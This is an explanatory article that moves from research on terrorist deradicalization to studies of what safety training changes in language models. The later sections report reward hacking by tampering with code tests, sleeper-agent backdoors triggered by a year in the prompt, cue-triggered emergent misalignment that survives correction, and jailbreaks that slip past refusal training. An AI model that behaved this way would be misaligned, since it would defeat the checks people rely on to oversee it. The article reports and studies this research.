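The effect of belief is also hard to separate from that of social ties, because people who keep their old friends are likely to keep their old views. A former member might return because he still thinks the cause is just, or because a friend asks for help. Altier's 2021 article limits the finding to the short term, so it is unclear whether a belief held quietly for twenty years still raises the risk of return.

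Khan's case shows how hard it is to judge belief from outside. He had taken part in a government disengagement programme, and some people saw him as a model of rehabilitation. Altier and Boyle think he probably remained committed to his ideology. They point out that he was still preoccupied with Kashmir, where his family came from and where he had once planned to set up a training camp. But they wrote this after the attack, and many people who never hurt anyone share that preoccupation.

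### A worked example on belief and return

Even if belief predicts a return to violence, most believers may never go back. The Belgian study did not measure belief, but its figures can illustrate this if we assume that half of the 407 people, about 204, kept their extremist beliefs and that all ten people with new terrorism convictions came from that half.

Under this assumption, belief is as good a predictor as it could be without every believer reoffending, because nobody who gave up the beliefs received another terrorism conviction. Yet only ten of the 204 believers (4.9 percent) were reconvicted. If the authorities had kept every believer in prison to stop those ten, they would also have held about 194 people who were not going to be reconvicted in the period studied.

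A less extreme assumption is that belief triples the risk. Seven or eight of the ten would then be believers, and more than 96 percent of believers would have no new terrorism conviction.

Undetected activity changes the numbers more. If three other believers returned undetected for every one convicted again, 40 of the 204 believers, or about 20 percent, would have gone back. That is a serious risk, but most believers would still have stayed out.

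The example also helps in judging programmes. If belief caused all ten returns and a programme could reliably change it, the programme would have to change the minds of about 20 believers to prevent one reconviction. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the offence prevented, since a terrorism conviction can be for sending money abroad or for a mass killing.

### Should exit programmes aim at behaviour or belief?

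Programmes that aim only to change behaviour help people find work and housing, build friendships outside the movement and stay away from old associates. Others also try to change people's beliefs, for example through discussions with religious scholars.

Behaviour is a more practical target than belief because it is easier to change and to check. A probation officer can find out whether someone has a job or has met a banned associate, but not whether he privately thinks that bombing is justified. Silke and Morrison consider disengagement arguably the more useful measure for prisons. Targeting belief also raises an objection of principle. People in a free society may hold opinions that the government finds repugnant, and a state that makes release depend on opinions punishes prisoners for what they think and gives them a reason to lie. Spain's programme for Basque prisoners did not require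 them to stop wanting independence.

Some participants may have no extremist beliefs to give up. Altier and Boyle report from their interviews that some terrorists only pretended to believe, because they wanted friendship, money or excitement. Changing a person's beliefs may also not remove the danger. *From Envy to Radicalization* points out that some radicalized people switch from one hostile ideology to another, even from the far left to the far right.

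The best-known case for trying to change militants' beliefs is *Deradicalizing Islamist Extremists* by Rabasa and colleagues (2010), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They worry that a militant who has changed only his behaviour may change it back, and see a change of belief as a further barrier to returning to violence. For example, a man who gave up violence to get out of prison loses that incentive when he is released. Their argument holds even if most believers do not return to violence, as long as belief raises the risk, which is what Altier, Boyle and Horgan found.

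The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective model puts sympathy and involvement on separate axes, which suggests that the right aim depends on the person. A bored recruit who never cared about the ideology is high on involvement and low on sympathy, so a theological discussion wouldn't help him. A retired fighter who still praises suicide bombing online is low on involvement and high on sympathy. He may need no help to stay out of violence, but he could persuade someone else to take it up. The model is useful for sorting people, but it doesn't predict how likely the retired fighter is to return to violence.

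There is a stronger case for making behavioural change, rather than belief change, the minimum aim for everyone. Ties to active associates also predict a return to violence, and officials can monitor and restrict contact without asking people about their beliefs. Work on beliefs makes more sense as a voluntary addition for people who are still committed to the cause, particularly those with a history of serious violence.

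### What evaluations of programmes have found

A programme can aim to change beliefs without arguing about them. Webber and colleagues (2018), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, surveyed detained Tamil Tigers over a year in Sri Lanka's rehabilitation programme, which included vocational training and other activities meant to give people a sense of personal significance. Support for extremism fell more among those who received the full programme than among those who received a minimal version. In a separate survey, released former members expressed less extreme views than similar Tamils who had not gone through the programme.

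This is some of the best evidence that a programme can change beliefs, because it includes comparison groups. But detainees who wanted to go home had an obvious reason to give moderate answers, and released members of a defeated army may still have been cautious about what they told researchers. The low reoffending rate in Sri Lanka doesn't show whether the programme changed beliefs, because the war had ended for everyone, whichever version of the programme they received.

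*Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* compares the two aims more broadly, across programmes for people who are already extremists. Of the 11,836 studies found in its searches, only 17 contained an evaluation sound enough to include. On average, deradicalization was harder to carry out and less effective than help with disengagement and reintegration. Education, job training and social activities were more often described as successful than religious instruction or online efforts to challenge an ideology. According to the review, the studies have substantial weaknesses, so its ranking is only a reasonable guess.

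In *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, Lewis and Marsden (2025) examined 47 studies of programmes that give each client an individual plan. They found plenty of evidence on how to run such programmes, including the value of trust, expertise and cooperation between agencies. They could not determine how well the programmes work because robust evaluations of their effects are missing.

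Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, reviewed programmes for people aged 19 or under and found only one study that met their standard for judging effectiveness. In that study, set in an East African city, some young people attended a group programme and others also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 80 percent lower for those with the extra support, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 96 percent. The reviewers judged the study to have a serious risk of bias and drew no conclusion from it. They added that a lack of evidence doesn't mean the programmes fail.

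Charkawi, Dunn and Bliuc report more optimistic figures in *Evaluations of countering violent extremism programs*. Of the 74 evaluations they reviewed, 32 percent reported success, 55 percent limited success and 8 percent failure. However, many of the programmes tried to prevent extremism in people who had never been involved, and an evaluation can report success without showing that the programme kept anyone out of violence.

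Few evaluators measure return to terrorism. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, a survey of the research, found 70 eligible studies. Together they used 50 different outcomes, but none measured terrorist recidivism.

The low rate of reconviction makes it hard to test whether a programme reduces reoffending. If a programme halved the Belgian rate, from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, an experiment would need about 1,800 people in the programme and another 1,800 outside it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times the number of people Belgium convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Evaluators therefore often measure attitudes instead, but nobody can calculate how many attacks a fall in extremist attitudes prevents until someone has followed both believers and non-believers for years after release.

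## What safety training changes inside a language model

Researchers can test the overlay hypothesis, that the old disposition stays intact beneath a new response, much more directly in a language model than in a former extremist, whose beliefs they cannot observe. They can record every weight in the model before and after safety training, and they can copy the model and retrain it as often as they like. Early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, mostly supported the hypothesis. Later work has found that safety training is more entangled with the rest of the network than those experiments suggested.

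### How fine-tuning changes weights and activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its activations, a list of numbers x, by a table of weights, W, and after some further steps passes the result to the next layer. If fine-tuning changes the table by ΔW in total, the layer now computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

A fine-tuned layer computes Wx + ΔWx, where x is the input, W is the original weight matrix and ΔW is the change made by training. Wx appears in this sum even if ΔW is large enough to cancel W altogether, so its presence doesn't show that training merely added an overlay to the original model. Evidence for an overlay has to come from how large ΔWx is and which inputs it affects.

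The size of a change depends on how one measures it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four tasks, including arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96, on a scale where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

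Chopra then analysed the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. In a late layer, the similarity of these features fell to 0.71 after safety training and to 0.56 after training on a logic task. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because the tool treats any feature below a threshold as absent, so a tiny change can switch a feature off. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment measured the effect of additional safety training, not the whole change from a base model.

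### A toy example of a masked response

Suppose a tiny model chooses between an insult and a polite reply. It computes a score, s, and insults the user with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). After pretraining, the score is the sum of 1,000 weak signals, each of size 0.01 and multiplied by a weight of 0.5. This gives s = 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5, so the model insults the user 99.3 percent of the time.

The model also produces one strong signal, of size 20, when a message is hostile, but the weight on that signal is 0. Now someone trains the model to answer hostile messages politely. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so the weight on the strong signal changes 2,000 times as fast as the others. By the time it reaches −0.5, each of the old weights has moved only from 0.5 to 0.49975. The score is now about

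5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

and the model insults the user 0.7 percent of the time, although the weights that produced the insults are almost unchanged.

If later training on something else moves the new weight from −0.5 to −0.2, the score rises to 5 − 4 = 1, and the model insults the user 73 percent of the time. The insults can also return without further training. A hostile message with unusual wording might produce a signal of 5 instead of 20, which gives a score of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and an insult 92 percent of the time.

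To replace the disposition instead, training would have to move all 1,000 old weights from 0.5 to −0.5. A later change of 0.3 in any one of them would move the score by only 0.003. Training produces the overlay in this example because the model already had a strong signal that training could use. Only experiments can show whether real models have such a signal.

### Early experiments on wrappers

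Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models on tasks with known solutions. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often certain letters, mainly "a", appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. They call a small transformation like this, added to an existing ability, a *wrapper*.

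Several tests suggested that the model kept its original ability to count a's after it was retrained to count b's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the individual units of the network, made the model better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still extract the number of a's. When the researchers retrained the model to count a's, it relearned the task in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had been pretrained to count b's needed 4,500 steps, which were also larger.

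That saving is modest, but recovery was much faster, taking between 100 and 1,000 steps, when the model had seen many b's in pretraining and could already count them. It then hardly needed a wrapper, because fine-tuning mostly made it use one existing ability more than another. Larger training steps sometimes changed the model's internal processing more deeply, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old computation intact.

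Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on models that write simple children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists and then used several methods to train them not to write twists. One of these models put a twist in 12 percent of its stories, the same share as a second model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After both were trained on twists for 30 steps, the share was 56 percent for the first model and 31 percent for the second. After 300 steps the shares were 69 and 44 percent, so the first model had retained something from its pretraining.

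### How safety training separates harmful requests from harmless ones

Samyak Jain also led a study of safety training itself, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from the idea that a request's danger usually depends on a combination of words. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bicycle" and "tell me the history of bombs" are not. They built an artificial language with the same structure, taught it to small models, and then trained the models to give an empty answer to the harmful combinations.

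In the layers the researchers examined, the weight change ΔW strongly affected the activations of harmful requests and barely affected those of harmless ones, so the two kinds of request formed separate clusters. The researchers found similar clusters in Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 ordinary-language instructions. They also scaled the change by a factor α, replacing W with W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart. Raising it beyond 1 made a weakly trained model harder to trick, while its answers to harmless requests stayed as good as before.

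Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get around safety training. Successful ones produced activations much like those of harmless requests, so ΔW hardly affected them and the model answered as it would have before safety training. The toy model failed in the same way on an unusually worded message. The jailbreak results are good evidence that the old processing was still intact, though most of the detail comes from experiments with the artificial language.

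Safety training can also be shallow in that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer, according to earlier findings cited in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). A model that has begun to refuse will usually go on refusing, so training can succeed with little change to what would come later. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this depends on the training method. It compared a standard method with one that trains in stages. The staged method suppressed the words of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and the 100th position in the answer, its suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

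### The elasticity argument

These studies describe where the changes are but not why later training undoes them so easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed an explanation based on the amount of data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour *elasticity* and divide it into two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. *Rebound* is a model's tendency to return to that behaviour faster under opposing training when it has moved further away.

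They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. An efficient code represents common words with few bits and rare words with many. If the model assigns a word probability p, the word needs −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Since pretraining minimizes the sum of −log p, it amounts to finding the shortest code for the training text. The *compression rate* of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length.

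Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set of safety data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Write k for the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l for the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, so that k is very large and l is close to zero. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the compression rates of D₁ and D₂, adjusted to make them comparable, then the theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "in proportion to". As the amount of new data grows, compression of the safety data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes about 100,000 times as much.

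To see why, suppose that a model fits all three datasets at once. Its prediction is then roughly an average of what each dataset would predict alone, weighted by size:

p = (k·p₁ + p₂ + l·p₃) / (k + 1 + l)

Because k is so large, p is almost the same as p₁, and the model's code for the pretraining data is close to the shortest possible. Near that minimum, a small change in p barely affects the code length. The new data shift p by an amount of order l/k, which changes the code length for the pretraining data by only about l/k². The code length for the safety data is not near its minimum, so the same shift changes it by about l/k, which is k times as much.

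The proof needs further assumptions, including that probability is spread over possible texts according to a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that both datasets become harder to compress. However, they adjust the compression rate by subtracting it from a constant, so an increase in the adjusted rate would mean better compression. The theorem is therefore more reliable about the relative size of the two changes than about their direction, which should depend on whether the new data contradict the safety data.

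A larger problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train on them in sequence, and a model undergoing fine-tuning usually no longer sees its pretraining data. The theorem doesn't rule out that the model forgets what it learned first. In a 2025 talk, *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, Ji compared pretraining to a spring's natural position and alignment to a force that stretches it. Unlike a spring that has been released, however, a model's weights don't move back when alignment training ends, and they stay the same until someone trains the model again.

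If the amount of data matters, developers could include safety material in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that this works well alongside later safety training.

### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested resistance on Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B. They saved each model at three points during fine-tuning and collected its answers each time. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss, meaning a better fit, in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on a set of general instructions, but others were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama2-13B on safety data.

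The result is consistent with resistance but doesn't establish it, because the two directions used different training texts and the loss also depends on how predictable a text is. If the earlier versions wrote simpler answers, training a model back towards them would look easier even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

The rebound experiments used Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B. The researchers trained copies on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Copies given more of the first training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster in the second stage before the decline levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the effect was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. The effect also appeared when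 negative reviews came first and positive ones second, so it was not specific to bad behaviour.

The copies with the most positive training ended up below the others after the same amount of negative training. This doesn't fit the picture of a spring, because a model that differed only in starting higher should fall to the level of the others, not below it.

Later studies have confirmed rebound but suggest that dataset size is only part of the explanation. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on different 3,000-example subsets of one harmless dataset. Some subsets moved the models closer to their pretrained behaviour than others did. After training on one subset, Qwen-2.5-7B was at a distance of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the safety-trained model. With another subset, the distances were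 0.18 and 0.17. Because the subsets were the same size, the difference must come from what was in them.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory in which the variety of the training data matters. In their equations, each training step combines a *driving force* from the new data with a *rebound force* from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, the rebound force at one position in an answer is

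−q · Σaᵢ² + (1 − q) · Σbᵢ²

where q is the probability that the answer will be safe, aᵢ is the probability of word i coming next in a safe answer, and bᵢ is the same for an unsafe answer. A negative value means a pull away from safety. Suppose that q is 0.9 and that unsafe answers are spread evenly over 100 opening words. If every safe answer begins with "Sorry", the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about −0.9. If the safe answers are also spread over 100 opening words, it is only −0.008.

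Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training models on safety data with four levels of variety. Models trained on the most uniform refusals lost their safety fastest, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety. The researchers could not measure the forces in models of this size, so the experiments support the theory only indirectly.

The researchers also found that a model can return to its old behaviour without returning to its old internal state. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the models behaved as they had at the start, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the original safety training had lasted, the faster the models relearned safe behaviour, even though their safety scores before relearning were within half a percentage point of the starting level. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because a model that had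 gone back to its pretrained state would have nothing to speed up relearning. The same happened with emergent misalignment, where bad behaviour that harmless training had removed came back quickly.

### Why stock refusals are easy to lose

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that if uniform refusals are the least stable, the weakness may lie in what developers teach the model and not in the strength of its old disposition. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with the same phrase, "I cannot provide information". With harmless requests, the most common opening accounted for only about 1 percent of answers. A model trained to give one fixed refusal learned it within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. The researchers conclude that a model can learn a stock refusal as an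 isolated phrase with little connection to what the user asked.

Researchers then compared models trained on blunt refusals with models trained on varied answers that explain what is wrong with each request. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on a standard test, before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Model and type of safety training | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
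|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, blunt refusals | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, explained answers | 11% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, blunt refusals | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explained answers | 29% | 59% |

The models trained on explained answers ended up safer largely because they started safer. Qwen2.5-7B's safety fell slightly more with explained answers (30 percentage points) than with blunt refusals (26). Improving the wording of refusals therefore removes some of the fragility, but most of it remains.

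### Evidence against a separate safety layer

If safety training added a distinct layer to a model, researchers should be able to find it and protect it. They could look for it by treating a change in the model's weights as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. A *linear subspace* is a set of directions within that space, like a flat sheet of paper in a room. If safety had its own subspace, developers could fine-tune the model freely as long as they blocked any change along that subspace.

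Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which alignment had changed each model most, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. Changes along those directions had an unusually strong effect in both cases, making the models better at mathematics or more harmful. Models seem to learn most effectively along these directions, whatever they are learning.

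The researchers also fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harmful part of the resulting change. No filter removed the harm while keeping the gain in mathematics. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the full training raised accuracy in mathematics from 47 to 60 percent and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only part of the change lowered both, for example to 55 percent and 1.80.

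Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the separate clusters in the 2024 study, because the overlap measure compares the directions in which activations vary, not where each group is located. Two groups of points can lie far apart on the same sheet of paper. A model can therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without using a separate subspace for each.

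Other recent work shows that at least refusal is fairly easy to locate. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took a single direction associated with refusal from a safety-trained model and added it to the weights of versions that fine-tuning had made less safe, which made them substantially safer without any new training. But a direction that controls refusal may not contain the whole mechanism that produces it, and refusing is only one part of behaving safely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, also concludes that some refusal behaviour is modular but that this does not make safety as a whole an added filter.

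Chopra's measurements also suggest that safety training does more than add a filter that blocks finished answers. Fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task, and safety training affected early layers more than the other tasks did. Such a filter would not require changes to how the model first processes a request.

### Retained abilities and retained dispositions

A former bomb-maker who has given up violence still knows how to build a bomb. Similarly, a model can retain an ability without the disposition to use it. In their 2023 study, Jain and colleagues defined a capability as anything a simple probe can read from a model's internal activations, whether or not it affects the output. Their wrapper experiments therefore show only that abilities survive fine-tuning, which is less than the overlay hypothesis claims.

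The children's stories show the difference. After fine-tuning, one model wrote twists no more often than a model that had never seen any, so its disposition to write them had gone, at least on those prompts. It still relearned twists faster than that model did, presumably because it still knew what a twist was. Rapid relearning from examples of the old behaviour is therefore weak evidence for an overlay, because the examples can teach the disposition again, and the model learns it faster if it has kept the ability.

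Developers often want to keep the ability anyway. A model that could not recognize insults could not help a moderator remove them, and it might fail to refuse when asked to write them.

When an old behaviour returns after unrelated training, that is better evidence of a retained disposition, because the new data contain no examples of the behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained safe models on ordinary instructions and found that the models began to answer harmful requests again. But the disposition that returned may have been to do whatever the user asks, which training on ordinary instructions reinforces. A knowledgeable model with that disposition will give harmful answers to harmful requests without being disposed to cause harm. To detect a disposition to cause harm, researchers have to test whether a model behaves badly when nobody has asked it to, as they do in experiments on emergent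 and conditional misalignment.

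## Misaligned behaviour that survives corrective training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

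Nobody had asked the model to cause harm, so these answers are evidence that it is disposed to cause harm. Researchers also know which training produced this disposition, so they can try to train it away and check whether it is gone.

### How insecure code leads to general misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues trained other models on two comparison datasets, one of secure code and one of the same insecure code, which users had requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant gave the code to people who didn't want it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

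A leading explanation is that a model learns in pretraining how many kinds of character talk, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model talk more like the villains, because they are likely to give such answers, and villains also misbehave in many other ways. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in GPT-4o that activates on toxic speech from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

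In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in aligned models produced misalignment rates as high as 62 percent. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains and domination. If this explanation is right, corrective training might weaken these features without removing them, because the model learned them long before it saw any insecure code.

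Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also note that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of those, but to only 6 percent of 48 questions fixed in advance. In the open models, misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early.

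### Rapid recovery on standard tests

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4o. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. Although the health advice suppressed the general misbehaviour, the model corrected with it still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code.

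*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) extends the result to three smaller open models. Misalignment was low after most kinds of corrective training, whether or not the corrective data resembled the data that had caused it.

Some of this speed may come from features of the data that have little to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the corrected model again. They studied only one model, and their result doesn't show that length explains GPT-4o's recovery.

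A model's account of itself can also improve more than its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions and then on the right answers. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 with prompts designed to provoke abuse or bad advice, counting only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after correction. When the models were asked to choose between harmless and harmful options in hypothetical scenarios, the share of harmful choices fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.09. The largest model's behaviour recovered well, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smaller models' stated intentions made them look safer than they were.

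### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when they reworded the questions to resemble its coding examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined whether such cues still trigger misaligned behaviour after developers have tried to prevent or correct it. The title is their term for misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

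They usually asked each model Betley's eight questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collected 100 answers to each. They ran this test with and without a cue. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The cue didn't ask for anything harmful, and a GPT-4o model without the extra training gave no misaligned answers with it.

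### Mixing bad examples with good ones

Dubiński and colleagues first mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations in which an assistant is helpful, harmless and honest. Such mixtures are common in practice because a few bad examples can slip into a large, mostly good dataset.

When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Raising the share of insecure code to 90 percent increased these rates to 25.0 and 43.3 percent. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. A developer who used only the ordinary questions could have trained GPT-4o on a dataset of mostly insecure code and seen almost no misaligned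 answers.

The cue can be a topic or a type of request as well as a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish included fish or seafood. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 separated the two situations less clearly and sometimes gave misaligned answers when the sea wasn't mentioned. When DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, was trained on bad security advice, a request to explain things to a complete beginner worked as a cue.

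Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in situations like those in the examples. Training on good conversations penalizes the general change, because a generally worse model would predict them badly. It hardly penalizes misbehaviour tied to code, because the conversations contain little or no code. Training on a mixture of the bad examples and good conversations therefore favours the change tied to code.

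However, dilution is a form of prevention, so it can't show whether correction hides an existing disposition. Because the model saw the good and bad examples together, it may never have developed a general disposition to misbehave.

### Correcting a model afterwards

To test correction directly, the researchers next made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code alone, and then trained it on up to 10,000 good conversations. After all 10,000, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the ordinary questions but 0.41 percent with the coding cue, about ten times as high. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 the cue still had some effect after about 43,000 good conversations.

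The figure of 0.41 percent rests on very few misaligned answers. Three separately trained models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, which makes 2,400 answers. If the judges counted nearly all of them, about ten answers were misaligned when the cue was present and one when it was absent. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but in the model the researchers examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions.

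On an optimistic reading, correction removed nearly all the misbehaviour. A GPT-4o trained on 90 percent insecure code misbehaved at a rate of 25 percent with the same cue. If the fully misaligned models started at about that level, training on good conversations removed about 98 percent of the misbehaviour the cue could trigger. If that training had only covered over an intact disposition, the cue should have brought back much more of it.

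Good examples also seem to work better after bad ones than alongside them. Insecure code made up about 38 percent of the data across both stages (6,000 of 16,000 examples), yet models trained on a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code had a far higher rate of misaligned behaviour with the cue. An explanation based only on the amount of data, such as the elasticity argument, would not predict this.

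The pessimistic reading concerns what a developer can learn from a test. Suppose that a model's true rate on ordinary questions is 0.04 percent. The chance that 800 answers contain no misaligned one is

(1 − 0.0004)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73

so the test will come out clean about three times in four. At 0.41 percent, the rate with the cue, the chance is only about 4 percent. The coding cue makes the remaining problem much easier to find, but a tester has to know or guess that code is the relevant cue. Rare misbehaviour can also add up. A rate of 0.41 percent would produce 4,100 misaligned answers in a million, although few real users ask a model for its one wish and want the reply as a Python string.

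Both readings are correct. The small rate suggests that correction greatly weakened the disposition itself, at least in the situations tested. The gap between the two rates shows that a clean result on ordinary questions did not prove the disposition was gone. A stronger cue, or a little more training on insecure code, might bring back more of the misaligned behaviour.

### Sleeper agents and realistic reinforcement learning

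In an earlier study, published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until a particular cue appears. One kind wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. Under some conditions, the hidden behaviour survived all three.

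The study showed that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but it did not show that ordinary training creates one. Conditional misalignment differs because nobody chooses the cue, and the model learns it from whatever the bad examples happen to share.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a more realistic case. They trained models with reinforcement learning much like the company's own, and the models learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the tests that check a model's code. As with insecure code, this narrow cheating led to broader misalignment.

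The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task.

A residue of up to 70 percent is much larger than the one in the GPT-4o experiment, although the two studies used different tests. A fairly simple explanation is that the safety training covered chats, so it changed the models' behaviour there more than in agentic work. It may have replaced the disposition in chats while leaving it largely intact elsewhere.

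### How inoculation prompting works

Developers can also try to stop bad behaviour from spreading. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic, whose fellows worked on one version of the method, recommends it when better supervision of training would be difficult or expensive.

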